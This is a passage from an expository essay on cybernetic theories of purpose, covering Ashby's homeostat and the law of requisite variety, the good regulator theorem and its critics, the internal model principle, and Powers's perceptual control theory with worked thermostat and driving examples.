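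Others have thought that this falls short of pursuing anything. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist who built small wheeled robots that sought out light, nicknamed the homeostat *Machina sopora*, the sleepy machine. He compared it to a cat by the fire that stirs only when disturbed, finds a comfortable position and goes back to sleep. He was right that something is missing, because animals explore, play and hunt before they are starving, and a system that changes only when something goes wrong does none of these. But staying comfortable is still a goal, so the comparison doesn't show that the homeostat lacks one.

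A more serious reason for saying no is that the limits don't matter to the homeostat. If a magnet swings to 50°, a relay simply closes, whereas an animal dies if its temperature goes far enough out of range. Di Paolo (2006), in a lecture called *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, describes Ashby's method as treating the organism first as a "purposeless machine", so that purpose has to be explained rather than assumed. He also finds a difficulty in the idea of an essential variable, because it is hard to see how such a variable can go out of bounds without killing the animal, or why it is essential if the animal survives. Ashby partly answered this by placing the critical states well short of the fatal ones. But the triggers for change are then warning signs, such as pain, that only roughly match what is dangerous. Ashby described a seven-year-old girl who felt no pain and whose mother had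 several times found her leaning against a hot stove.

The homeostat has a goal if having a goal means reliably correcting departures from a certain range. Those who deny that it has one also require that the range matter to the system itself, which no relay can supply. Ashby later made the first standard even easier to meet by treating any system that settles into a stable state as adapted in some minimal sense.

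### A thousand wheels

The homeostat's method of random rewiring becomes impractical for large systems because it can take too many trials to succeed, and Ashby pointed out that a success on the millionth trial is no better than a failure.

One difficulty is that stable wirings become rare as units are added. One unit with a random connection to itself is stable half the time, and two units with random connections are stable about a quarter of the time. Ashby drew larger sets of connections from his random number table, tested them for stability by hand, and concluded that one should assume a large system is unstable unless there is evidence to the contrary.

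The waiting time also depends on whether partial successes can be kept. Imagine 1,000 wheels, each with two equally likely sides, A and B. The goal is for every wheel to show A.

| Rule | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|
| Spin all the wheels together, and start again unless every one shows A | 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹ |
| Spin one wheel until it shows A, then go on to the next | 2,000 |
| Spin all the wheels together, but leave each one alone once it shows A | about 11 |

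Under the first rule, getting 999 wheels right is no progress. Under the second, each wheel takes two spins on average. Under the third, about half of the remaining wheels land correctly in each round, so only about one is left after ten rounds, and finishing takes roughly one more round on average.

Ashby's own version had 1,000 variables, each with an even chance of becoming stable in any second. He put the first case at about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. For the second he printed "about 8 minutes", but his formula gives 2,000 seconds, or just over half an hour. The error doesn't affect the argument. He also gave the example of a crystal, which contains billions of molecules and could never form if they all had to fall into place at once. It grows because each molecule that lands correctly stays there.

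The homeostat is closer to the first rule than to the third, because every magnet affects every other, and an unstable part can push the rest out of bounds. Unlike a child, who can learn two times three without forgetting two times two, the homeostat loses its adaptation to one environment when it adapts to another. If the first environment returns, the machine has to start again.

A single wiring might suit two environments, as one did when Ashby repeatedly reversed a connection. But finding one that suits many environments can take far too long. Suppose that the machine tries ten wirings a second and each has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment. On average, it would take 100 seconds to find a wiring that suits three environments and about 320 billion years to find one that suits twenty.

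### Loosely joined parts

Ashby's solution was to drop the assumption that everything affects everything else. The opposite extreme is an animal made of many small ultrastable systems with no connections between them, so each can find its own stable wiring without disturbing the others. The animal then improves gradually without losing what it has already learned. The zoologist George Parker had found something similar in sea anemones. When he alternated bits of meat with filter paper soaked in meat juice on one side of an anemone's mouth, the tentacles on that side learned after eight or ten trials to reject the paper. The tentacles on the other side still accepted it and had to learn separately.

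But an animal made of completely separate parts could not coordinate them. Ashby used the example of a learner driver, who swerves towards the pavement when trying to change gear. A skilled driver has learned to keep steering and changing gear apart, but still has to combine steering with watching the road. Ashby therefore proposed variables that stay constant except under certain conditions, so that connections between parts form and break as circumstances change. He was still working on the problem in 1956, when he noted in Volume 20 of his journal a better proof than the one in *Design for a Brain* that a system which accumulates adaptations needs separate learning parts.

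The proposal works only if the problem can also be divided into parts that can be solved separately. Under the third rule for the wheels, somebody can see which wheels show A. A combination lock with 1,000 two-way switches stays shut until every switch is right, so dividing the person trying to open it into separate parts would not help. An animal is better off to the extent that its hunger, balance and body temperature give separate warnings, and each warning reaches the parts responsible for the trouble. Ashby assumed that much of the world can be divided in this way, but he did not show how a brain sends each warning to the right place.

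Ashby also thought that critics underestimated how much practice an animal gets. By the time an adult can put the cap on a fountain pen without damaging the nib, he or she has threaded needles, put keys into keyholes, pushed buttons through buttonholes and replaced corks in bottles, and each of these is an occasion for correction. He suggested that the number of such occasions in a human life might be comparable to the number of times natural selection has acted on an established species.

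### Later homeostats

Some later versions dealt with forgetting. *Mortal Computation* (2023), a survey of machines that resemble living things, describes an extension of the homeostat in which a memory of past successes influenced the choice of new settings, so the machine became stable faster. It also describes a network of threads that grew as current passed between electrodes. When the experimenters changed the distribution of the current, the network's structure changed. When they restored the original distribution, the old structure grew back, and it grew back faster the longer it had been there the first time, an advantage Ashby's homeostat lacked.

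*Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) applies the two loops to Hopfield networks, artificial neural networks that store patterns as stable states. The fast loop recalls and adjusts memories within a fixed structure. When it fails, the slow loop changes the structure by adding memory units. Unlike the homeostat, it also merges duplicate units, so the network does not keep growing.

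Williams simulated homeostats with between 4 and 50 units, which let him measure the effect of size. Each unit had a target range for its output and switched to new random settings whenever its output left that range. He compared two methods, one that changed the strengths of the connections into a unit and one that changed the curve relating the unit's input to its output. When the units changed their curves, nearly all the networks settled within about 30 steps. When they changed only their connections, some networks never settled, because a unit's fixed curve might not pass through its target range, and then no choice of connections could bring its output into that range.

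Larger networks were less likely to settle as a whole, as Ashby had predicted, and so were networks with narrower target ranges. But the effect of size was far smaller than the first rule for the wheels would suggest, probably because a unit inside its range keeps its settings, so the number of settled units tends to grow. When Williams disturbed a single unit, however, its changes sometimes pushed others out of range and set off a cascade through the network, though the cascades became rarer as the units found more robust settings.

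Ashby had imagined a homeostat on wheels whose limits would make it seek bright places. Battle simulated one in *Ashby's Mobile Homeostat* (2014). Its two units affect each other only through the robot's movements. Anyone running the simulation can swap the robot's eyes and see whether it adapts again. The physical robot that Battle described in 2015 also has two units, each driving one motor, and four light sensors around its body. Every three seconds it checks whether the light has fallen below a minimum or a motor is stuck at its limit, and rewires itself if so. Battle counted a wiring as stable if it lasted 20 checks, or one minute.

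The robot found a wiring that made it drive backwards around the lamp about once every 6.7 seconds. It also found many wirings that made it spin on the spot, which Battle calls degenerate. They failed only by his standard, because the robot's limits required enough light and a robot spinning near a lamp has enough. Battle also helped the robot by programming it to back away after a collision and to return to a set distance from the lamp if it strayed too far. The experiment therefore shows that random rewiring can produce something that looks like seeking light, but that the limits alone do not select it.

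Di Paolo dealt with this problem by using simulated evolution. In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), he evolved simulated robots to approach lights while keeping the activity of their artificial neurons within bounds. A neuron whose activity went out of bounds began to change its connections. He then swapped the robots' left and right sensors, which none of them had experienced before. The robots lost their ability to approach lights, their neurons became unstable and their connections started changing, and eventually they approached lights again. They had no instruction to find lights, and as in the homeostat, only internal instability triggered change. The robots recovered because evolution had linked approaching lights to neural stability by selecting for both. Without that history, a robot's neurons might just as well have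 stabilized while it drove away from the light.

*Neural Autopoiesis* (2020) looks for a similar process in living tissue, starting from Ashby's view that adaptive behaviour comes from keeping internal conditions steady. It reports experiments on networks of living neurons in a dish and on simulated networks, and proposes a rule by which such networks learn to avoid outside stimulation. The connections between neurons strengthen and weaken gradually, rather than jumping to random settings as the homeostat's switches do.

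*Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) extends ultrastability to fungi, which have no neurons. It argues that what matters is how a system organises itself to keep its internal order, and that the system need not be alive. It also links Ashby to the enactivists, who hold that living things have purposes of their own, by claiming that ultrastable systems reorganise themselves to preserve their own internal standards. But ultrastability alone cannot be what makes a purpose a system's own, because the homeostat is ultrastable too and Ashby set its standard at 45°. A fungus may have standards of its own because it has to stay alive.

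## What a successful regulator must contain

The homeostat kept its magnets within bounds without containing any description of its surroundings. Ashby still came to think that any successful regulator needs enough different responses, as he argued in 1956, and must also be a model of whatever it regulates, as he and Roger Conant claimed in 1970. The second claim matters for definitions of purpose because Richard Taylor had defined purposeful behaviour by belief and desire, which seems to rule out torpedoes. But if every machine that reliably reaches its goal has to contain a model of the world, such machines have something close to beliefs.

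### Regulation as a game

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby describes regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. The disturbance, D, picks a row. The regulator, R, sees the choice and picks a column. R wins if the outcome in that cell belongs to an acceptable set. When a cat attacks a mouse, D is the attack and R is the mouse's response. The acceptable outcomes are the states that people would still call a living mouse.

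Suppose the weather would leave a room between 1 and 9 degrees colder than the dial setting, and the heater has three settings, which add 2, 5 or 8 degrees. The table shows how far above or below the dial setting the room ends up, with the best choice in bold.

| Cooling by the weather | Low (+2) | Medium (+5) | High (+8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **+1** | +4 | +7 |
| 2 | **0** | +3 | +6 |
| 3 | **−1** | +2 | +5 |
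| 4 | −2 | **+1** | +4 |
| 5 | −3 | **0** | +3 |
| 6 | −4 | **−1** | +2 |
| 7 | −5 | −2 | **+1** |
| 8 | −6 | −3 | **0** |
| 9 | −7 | −4 | **−1** |

The heater keeps the room within a degree of the dial setting, but three temperatures are still possible, and no other way of choosing heater settings leaves fewer. The nine entries in each column are all different, so any two kinds of weather that get the same heater setting lead to different temperatures. With nine kinds of weather and only three heater settings, at least one setting must be used for three or more kinds of weather, which produce at least three temperatures.

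In general, a table with *r* rows and *c* columns leaves at least *r*/*c* outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, where variety is the number of distinguishable possibilities. He summarized it as "only variety can destroy variety". To hold the room at exactly the dial setting in all nine kinds of weather, the heater would need nine settings.

The law assumes that no outcome appears twice in a column, which means that if the regulator never changed its response, every difference between disturbances would show up in the outcome. Often the surroundings already absorb some of these differences, as a tortoise's shell does with bites and knocks. If an outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes drops to *r*/(*ck*). If thick walls gave the first three kinds of weather the same effect, and likewise the next three and the last three, *k* would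 be 3 and three settings could be enough to keep the temperature constant.

Ashby also proved a version for disturbances that keep coming with various probabilities. It uses entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, which is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely and zero when only one can happen. If *H*(*D*), *H*(*R*) and *H*(*E*) are the entropies of the disturbance, the response and the outcome, then

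*H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) + *H*<sub>*D*</sub>(*R*) − *H*(*R*),

where *H*<sub>*D*</sub>(*R*) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. The condition is now that, for a known response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. If the nine kinds of weather are equally likely, *H*(*D*) is 3.170 bits. The heater's setting has an entropy of 1.585 bits and depends entirely on the weather, so *H*<sub>*D*</sub>(*R*) is zero and the room keeps at least 1.585 bits of uncertainty, which is the entropy of three equally likely outcomes. If the heater chose its settings at random, *H*<sub>*D*</sub>(*R*) would equal *H*(*R*) and the minimum would go back up to 3.170. Variety in the response therefore helps only if the response is matched to the disturbance, which is the relation that Sommerhoff had called directive correlation.

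The entropy version treats the regulator as a communication channel, whose capacity limits how much uncertainty it can remove. In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's bridge can order one of nine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits a second. These controls are normally sufficient, so the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten the ship normally amount to no more than about 6.3 bits a second.

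Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law "a limited tautology" and complained that people treat it as an empirical truth. Ashby would have accepted much of this. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it concerns which arrangements of a table are possible. Experiments are needed to supply the tables and to determine whether a real table meets the law's condition.

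The law also does not specify which outcomes are acceptable. A heater that added 12, 15 or 18 degrees would leave the room 9, 10 or 11 degrees too warm, with no more variety than before. Ashby treated keeping outcomes within the acceptable range as a separate requirement. He also pointed out that if a regulator can force any outcome in the table, someone else can control the result completely by choosing the target.

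### The theorem of Conant and Ashby

Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem proves less than they concluded from it. They claimed that designers of regulators would now have to make models, and that nobody could any longer doubt that the brain models its environment.

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem concerns a system whose possible states have fixed probabilities. The regulator responds to the state, perhaps with some randomness, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby mention several standards of success, including keeping the outcome within a set of good ones, but in their proof a regulator is optimal simply if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible.

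The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state. Such a regulator cannot be optimal, because in that state it could always produce whichever of the two is more common overall, and making the probabilities more unequal lowers the entropy. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) gives an example with three equally likely states. In two of them, the regulator gets the same outcome. In the third, it chooses at random between an action that leads to that outcome and one that leads to another. The two outcomes then have probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6, with an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always takes the first action in the third state, the entropy is zero.

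An optimal regulator may choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby regard this as needless complexity. Removing the randomness leaves a rule that assigns exactly one action to each state, which they write as a mapping *h* from the states *S* to the actions *R*. In the theorem, "model" means only this mapping.

The bold cells in the heater's table are such a mapping. If the nine kinds of weather are equally likely, every other choice of settings gives a higher entropy, so the theorem applies and the heater is a "model" of the weather. But the heater's setting shows only whether the weather is taking away 1 to 3 degrees, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9.

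A regulator's action can be a function of the system's state and still carry no information about that state. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole. The simplest optimal regulator is then a putter fixed at any angle, such as 63 degrees. A constant angle is technically a function of the hole's position, but it reveals nothing about that position. At the other extreme, Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that only copies its input would count as a model. The theorem's proof assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, so the regulator never has to infer it.

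Low entropy is also an odd standard for a good regulator, because a regulator can meet it by producing the same unwanted outcome almost every time. Harwood repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that almost always brings the room to 350°F. Thobani suggests that Conant and Ashby may have seen keeping the outcome within a narrow range as the hard part, and where that range lies as a matter of choice. That is a reasonable way to study regulation, but it means that the theorem cannot be used to identify a regulator's goal.

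The theorem does not cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby concede that a regulator can do just as well without being a model, but call such regulators "unnecessarily complex". Their title omits this exception, and many readers have taken the title literally. Thobani lists psychologists and roboticists who cite the theorem as proof that brains or robots need internal models. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, describe good regulation as a one-to-one match between regulator and system and connect it to the world models of artificial intelligence. The theorem doesn't require a one-to-one match, as the heater with its three settings for nine kinds of weather shows.

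### How a thermostat fares

A household thermostat does not fit the theorem easily. In the discussion of Harwood's post, Richard Kennaway objected that a thermostat senses the temperature of the room, which is the outcome, and not the weather. In the theorem, the regulator responds to the system's state and the outcome follows, with no path from the outcome back to the regulator, so in Kennaway's view the theorem excludes every system that senses what it controls. Harwood replied that one can divide time into steps, so that the temperature at one step affects the thermostat at the next. Kennaway answered that a room thermostat has no time step.

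Conant and Ashby thought their theorem also covered control by error, with the regulator's actions as a function of the events in the rest of the system. The proportional heater meets this condition, since its output, 9 × (20 − *T*), is a function of the room's temperature *T*. But a thermostat wired backwards, which heats a hot room, meets it too, so the condition does little to distinguish a working regulator from a faulty one. Wentworth says the theorem is trivial for feedback control. An on/off thermostat does not even meet the condition, because between its two switching temperatures the furnace may be on or off, depending on what happened earlier.

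The heater that measures only the outdoor temperature fits the theorem better than the feedback heater does, since its output depends directly on the disturbance. Yet the feedback heater coped better with an open window, so in this case feedback succeeds without a model.

Wentworth also worked out when a regulator does have to build a model of the system. In his version, the regulator receives information in two stages and must store what it needs from the first until the second arrives. The second stage determines which of many possible problems the regulator faces, and these are varied enough that any difference in what the first stage revealed about the system could change the best decision. An optimal regulator that stores as little as possible must then store exactly the probabilities of the system's states, given what it learned at the first stage. A traveller who can look at a map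 for one minute before finding out which town to go to is in a similar position. A thermostat is not, because it always faces the same problem and can read the temperature again whenever it needs to.

### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham gave control engineers a more rigorous result in the 1970s. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) says informally that a good controller incorporates a model of whatever process generates the signals it has to track. The familiar example is the integrator, which removes a proportional heater's remaining error by building up its output. In steady freezing weather, an integrator can keep a room at exactly 20° because its output, like the weather, stays constant once the error is zero. If the outdoor temperature rises and falls over the day, an integrator always lags a little, and removing the error completely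 takes a component that oscillates with the same period. Wonham's general theorem assumes that regulation is perfect, that outside events affect the controller only when there is an error, that the controller's behaviour depends on the state of the outside world, and that the whole system settles into a condition the outside world determines. It follows that, once regulation is perfect, the controller's states change in step with those of the outside world, with a different controller state for each outside state.

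This sense of "model" is much stronger than a mapping that might be constant, but it applies to fewer devices. It excludes the proportional heater, which never reaches zero error. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, note that the assumption about errors fails for a controller that must keep reacting to noise to stay within a margin, which also rules out the on/off thermostat. They find it hard to justify the further assumption that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

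Thobani doubts that meeting even the stronger sense is enough to make something a model. His counterexample is the suspension spring of a bicycle on bumpy ground. Each height of the ground compresses the spring to a different length, and on level ground the length stays the same. The spring therefore meets the definition, but nobody would say that it contains a model of the terrain. For Thobani, a model must make predictions that represent something in the world and that an agent can use to guide its actions.

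### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) ask whether an observer can consistently describe a regulator as having beliefs, instead of whether the regulator is a model. They prove, without any of the special assumptions of the earlier theorems, that an observer always can if the regulator succeeds.

One definition of a good regulator starts with an agent and an environment that affect each other step by step. The agent's state determines its action, and its next state depends on its present state and on what it senses. An observer chooses a *good set* of combinations of agent state and environment state. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a *regulating set*, which is a set of one or more combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

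An on/off thermostat, for example, is either heating or idle. In each step, the room warms by one degree if the thermostat is heating and cools by one if it is idle. The thermostat then reads the new temperature. It switches to heating at 19° or below, switches to idle at 21° or above, and stays as it was at 20°. The observer counts 19° to 21° as good. If the room starts at 19° with the thermostat heating, it goes to 20°, 21°, 20° and back to 19°, and repeats this cycle forever. The regulating set consists of heating at 19° or 20° and idle at 20° or 21°.

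The observer can now read off the beliefs. When the thermostat is heating, it "believes" that the room is at 19° or 20°, and when it is idle, that the room is at 20° or 21°. These beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would:

- Someone who knows that the room is at 19° or 20° and that the heating is on will expect 20° or 21° next.
- If the thermometer then shows 21°, the thermostat switches to idle, and the belief "20° or 21°" includes the truth.
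- If it shows 20°, the thermostat goes on heating, and its belief is "19° or 20°". This is vaguer than the reading, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget things as long as it never rules out what might be true.

Every temperature that the thermostat "believes" possible is also one that the observer counts as good, so according to those beliefs the thermostat is succeeding. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that update consistently and imply that its goal is always met. The proof is short because the beliefs are the regulating set in another form. If the pair of agent and environment states can never leave the set, the attributed beliefs can never exclude the actual state of the environment.

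The beliefs depend on the observer's choices. Suppose another observer counts anything from 15° to 25° as good and takes the largest possible regulating set. The same thermostat then "believes", while heating, that the room is somewhere between 15° and 24°. Neither observer has made a mistake. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and say that the observer decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and how to interpret the way it does it.

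The theorem therefore does not supply the beliefs that Taylor's definition requires. It also covers objects much simpler than a thermostat. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has one state and does nothing. An observer can interpret it as believing that the environment is in one of the acceptable states, but this belief never changes because the doorstop's state never changes. They call such an interpretation trivial and see little reason to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would match what the detective knows after questioning witnesses and ruling out suspects. The thermostat has only two beliefs, which overlap at 20°, so it is much closer to the doorstop than to the detective.

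Virgo and colleagues have no method for separating the trivial parts of an interpretation from the rest, so telling a trivial model, like a doorstop's, from a substantial one, like a detective's, remains a matter of judgement. But their treatment of triviality does explain how simple robots that steer by direct connections between sensors and motors can succeed without any apparent model. These robots have models only in the sense that an observer can attribute models to them, and those models may be close to trivial. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must begin by making a model.

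The good set can also describe the agent's own condition, such as a body temperature within safe limits. Virgo and colleagues infer that anything that regulates itself well can be interpreted as having a model of its environment, even though its goal concerns only itself. They suggest that the good set could be all the states in which the system still exists, so that an observer would not have to choose the goal. But a doorstop also goes on existing, so this definition would exclude it only if it also required the system to do something to keep itself in existence.

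## Control of perception: Powers's account of purposeful behaviour

A thermostat can keep a room warm when a window is open, although nothing in it detects windows. William Powers thought that people act on the same principle. He had repaired control systems during the Second World War, and after reading Wiener and Ashby in 1952 he began to apply control engineering to human behaviour with the physicist R. K. Clark. The clinical psychologist R. L. McFarland soon joined them. In *A general feedback theory of human behavior*, Powers, Clark and McFarland (1960) described a person as a large set of feedback loops, in which higher loops set the reference values of lower ones. Powers (1973) expanded the theory into a book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception*.

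At the time, most psychologists treated behaviour as a response to a stimulus. Lindsay (1974), who reviewed Powers's book for *Science*, thought that Powers exaggerated how universal this view was, but agreed that his model was fundamentally different from it.

### The claim and its equations

In Powers's theory, a control system controls its sensed input, varying its output as needed to keep that input near a reference value. He calls this input a perception, meaning any signal inside the system that stands for some quantity. A perception need not be conscious, so a thermostat's reading counts.

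| Part of the loop | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Input | *p* = *q* | the perception *p* matches an outside quantity *q* |
| Error | *e* = *r* − *p* | the error is the reference value *r* minus the perception |
| Output | *o* = *Ke* | the action *o* is the error multiplied by a constant *K* |
| Environment | *q* = *Fo* + *d* | the quantity depends on the action, with a strength *F*, and on the disturbance *d* |

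All four equations hold at once, because the action affects the input while the input is affecting the action. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, accordingly solves a similar set of equations simultaneously. Substituting each equation into the next gives *p* = *FK*(*r* − *p*) + *d*. If *G* is the loop gain, *FK*, then

*p* = (*Gr* + *d*) / (1 + *G*) and *o* = *K*(*r* − *d*) / (1 + *G*).

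The formula for *p* is the same one that gave the temperature of the heated room. When *G* is large, *p* is close to *r* whatever the disturbance is, and *o* is close to (*r* − *d*)/*F*. The perception stays near the reference value because the action offsets changes in the disturbance. Powers and colleagues meant this to describe a loop that has had time to settle. They left out the conditions for stability, on the grounds that people are normally stable.

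The input equation is the simplest possible, but a perception may combine many quantities. Marken repeats Powers's example of lemonade, whose taste depends on the proportions of sugar, acid, oils and water. A person who adds sugar until the drink tastes right is controlling that combination, although no single substance in the glass corresponds to it.

### A driver in a gusting wind

Suppose a driver wants to stay in the centre of a lane, so *r* is 0. For every centimetre the car seems to be off centre, the driver turns the wheel 3 degrees the other way, and each degree moves the car 10 centimetres. The loop gain is then 30. In *Living Control Systems*, a collection of his papers, Powers typically estimated gains of about 30 or more for people in his experiments. For simplicity, the example assumes a steady wind would push the car a fixed distance if the driver did nothing. A real car would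 keep drifting, but the pattern is the same.

| Wind | Where the wind alone would put the car | Steering wheel | Where the car is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | centre | straight | centre |
| Light, from the right | 62 cm left | 6° right | 2 cm left |
| Strong, from the right | 155 cm left | 15° right | 5 cm left |
| Moderate, from the left | 93 cm right | 9° left | 3 cm right |

The wheel moves through 24 degrees while the car stays within 5 centimetres of the centre of its lane. If the driver held the wheel at one angle, the next change in the wind would push the car out. Nothing in the loop measures the wind. *DEMO1*, a tutorial on control (Powers, 1990), points out that the wind is different from its effect on the car, and that steering removes most of that effect.

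The driver can also change the goal. If the driver sets *r* to 31 centimetres right of centre, perhaps to avoid a pothole, the car sits 30 centimetres to the right in still air, with the wheel turned 3 degrees to the right. In the strong wind from the right, the car sits 25 centimetres to the right, with the wheel at 18 degrees.

### Does it matter whether the input or the output is controlled?

Since the loop is a circle, "controls its input" and "controls its output" might describe the same thing. A correspondent whose message appears in *Closed Loop* told Powers that the engineers' description of control did not seem to contradict his. The correspondent wrote that, for a driver, the input is the path to follow and the output is the car's position.

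Part of this disagreement is about words. Engineers often use "output" for the result they care about, whereas Powers uses it for the action, here turning the wheel. He agrees that an engineer's device also controls an outside result, because its designer has made sure that the sensor measures that result accurately. But the descriptions give different predictions when something disturbs the loop at different points. In the table, the driver again aims for the centre.

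| What happens | Steering wheel | Where the car is | Where the car seems to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind would push the car 62 cm left | 6° right | 2 cm left | 2 cm left |
| Someone pulls on the wheel, enough to turn it 6.2° left | 0.2° left | 2 cm left | 2 cm left |
| Glasses make the car seem 62 cm further left than it is | 6° right | 60 cm right | 2 cm left |

The car's perceived position stays near the driver's reference value with or without wind, and even when something interferes with the driver's eyesight. It is just as accurate to say that the driver controls the car's actual position until that interference occurs, but an ordinary wind is enough to make it wrong to say that the driver controls the wheel.

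In the driving example, the relation between wind and steering depends almost entirely on the car. In the strong wind, the driver turns the wheel 15 degrees, and a driver who responds twice as strongly to each centimetre of error turns it 15.2 degrees. But if the car's steering is twice as responsive, the original driver turns the wheel only 7.6 degrees. Even with good data, an experimenter who plots responses against stimuli may therefore think that the curve describes the person when it mainly describes the surroundings, a mistake Powers called a behavioural illusion.

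Powers argues that the driver controls the surroundings, rather than the reverse, because the two differ in gain. People respond strongly to small errors, whereas a road or a wind doesn't amplify anything. One could object that the wind controls the driver just as much, since it determines the angle of the wheel, and the wheel returns almost to that angle when someone pulls on it. But if the driver falls asleep, nothing brings the wheel back. Powers accepts that two systems can control each other's output when both have high gain, as two people may.

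### Where the goal is

In the 1943 account, signals from the goal guide the torpedo. The goal is a final condition or, in the 1950 reply to Taylor, an object such as a ship. For Powers, the torpedo's controls use signals from the ship only to detect the current situation, and the goal is a reference value that is inside the system from the start. The goal need not be a final condition, since keeping a car in its lane has no last step. Powers thought that much of what looks like working towards a goal is a slow loop correcting a large error. Marken credits the 1943 paper with recognising that control systems are purposeful, but argues that a purposeful system must not only head for a goal but also vary its actions to overcome whatever gets in the way.

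Powers blamed part of the confusion on a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics*, where an arrow labelled "input" enters the point at which the system subtracts one signal from another. Psychologists took this arrow for a stimulus reaching the senses, but it is the reference value. Engineers draw it coming from outside because people set a machine's goal from outside, by turning a dial. According to Powers, an animal's reference value comes from inside, and the sensory signal enters at the start of Wiener's feedback path.

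The same mistake can affect experiments on pilots and gunners. In a typical tracking task, the subject uses a handle to keep a moving pointer on a mark, and the experimenter calls the distance between them the error. Powers argued that this distance is only something the subject sees. The subject could also keep the pointer a fixed distance above the mark, as a helmsman might keep the compass reading a few degrees east of the intended course because magnetic north lies west of true north. The subject keeps the pointer on the mark because they have accepted the experimenter's instructions as a reference value.

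A reference value for catching mice would also give a cat at an empty mousehole a goal, but the equations cannot show that the cat's brain contains such a value.

### Against computing actions in advance

In other theories, the brain works out the muscle commands before a movement begins. Powers thought this a very poor design. The brain would have to predict every disturbance and know how tired each muscle was and how the car or tool would respond. Small errors would also grow, because muscles produce forces, and a force changes an object's position only through its acceleration and speed. If a driver computed the steering for the strong wind from a forecast that was 10% too low, the car would end up about 15 centimetres off centre, compared with 5 for the driver who uses feedback. A gust that was not in the forecast would have its full effect on the car.

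Powers's view is nearly the opposite of Conant and Ashby's. They thought that correcting errors was inferior to sensing their causes. Powers allowed that sensing a disturbance in advance might occasionally help, but not that it could replace feedback. A snake's strike is an awkward case for him because the snake cannot use its eyes to correct it. His theory can explain part of the strike, since feedback loops in the snake's muscles can still correct the movement, but the snake has to aim correctly beforehand.

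The theory allows for plans. A higher loop can run through a stored sequence of reference values, so the plan specifies what the person should perceive at each moment, and the lower loops produce the muscle forces needed. When Powers and colleagues asked people to follow a fingertip moving in a circle and then stopped it without warning, the followers kept circling for nearly half a second.

The rival theories also differ on why complicated actions take longer. If the brain computes its outputs, the delay should come from preparing the commands, whereas if it controls perceptions, much of the delay should come from recognising the thing it controls. Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013), in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, separated these explanations by having people press the same button to correct a shape, a direction of motion or a sequence of sizes. The button press was equally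 simple each time, but people needed a slower display to control the sequence than the shape, as Powers's theory predicts. This counts against theories that attribute all the delay to preparing commands, but a theory of computed output that also allows time for recognition could explain it.

### Higher loops and lower loops

Powers illustrated the hierarchy with a soldier holding out an arm. If someone pushes the arm, the soldier's muscles push back, so the arm's position is under control. To point at a passing helicopter, the soldier must move the arm, but the loop that holds it still would resist a direct push from a higher loop just as it resists a push from outside. The higher loop therefore changes the lower loop's reference value. It senses the angle between the arm and the line of sight to the helicopter and sets a new position for the arm to hold.

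The same pattern continues downwards. Powers estimated that 600 to 800 small loops at the bottom each control the strain in one tendon. On his account, a signal from the brain to the spinal cord sets the strain that the tendon's sensors should report, rather than ordering the muscle to contract by a certain amount. The loop then adjusts the muscle until the sensors report that strain. Lower levels of the hierarchy explain how someone does something, and higher levels explain why. The soldier tightens muscles to hold the arm in place, holds it there to point at the helicopter, and perhaps points at it to obey an order.

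Lower loops have to be faster than the loops that use them. In a demonstration by Powers and colleagues, one person holds out an arm and agrees to swing it down as soon as they feel a push. Another person then gives the arm a sudden push downwards. The arm springs back up before it swings down, because the spinal loop corrects the push before the higher loop has changed the reference value.

In 1960 they proposed six levels of perception:

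| Level | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | signals from single sense organs | the stretch of a muscle |
| 2 | sensations | the feeling of effort in a clenched fist |
| 3 | configurations | two fingertips touching |
| 4 | sequences | the order of sounds in a tune |
| 5 | relationships | one man chasing another |
| 6 | organised systems | a government or a scientific discipline |

They admitted that the levels might be peculiar to their culture, or even to themselves. *The Control of Perception* later added transitions between configurations and sequences, and by 1988 Powers had eleven levels and had moved relationships below sequences. The general idea that some loops set the goals of others does not depend on any of these lists, and Powers thought that other people would have to fill in the details.

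### Conflict

Two loops can share a variable if some value of it satisfies both, but they conflict if they have different reference values for it. For example, two people might hold the same steering wheel, each responding as strongly as the driver above. One wants the car 31 centimetres left of centre and the other wants it 31 centimetres right. The car stays in the centre, and each person pushes the wheel hard enough to turn it 93 degrees. Either of them alone would need to turn it only 3 degrees to hold the car almost where they wanted it.

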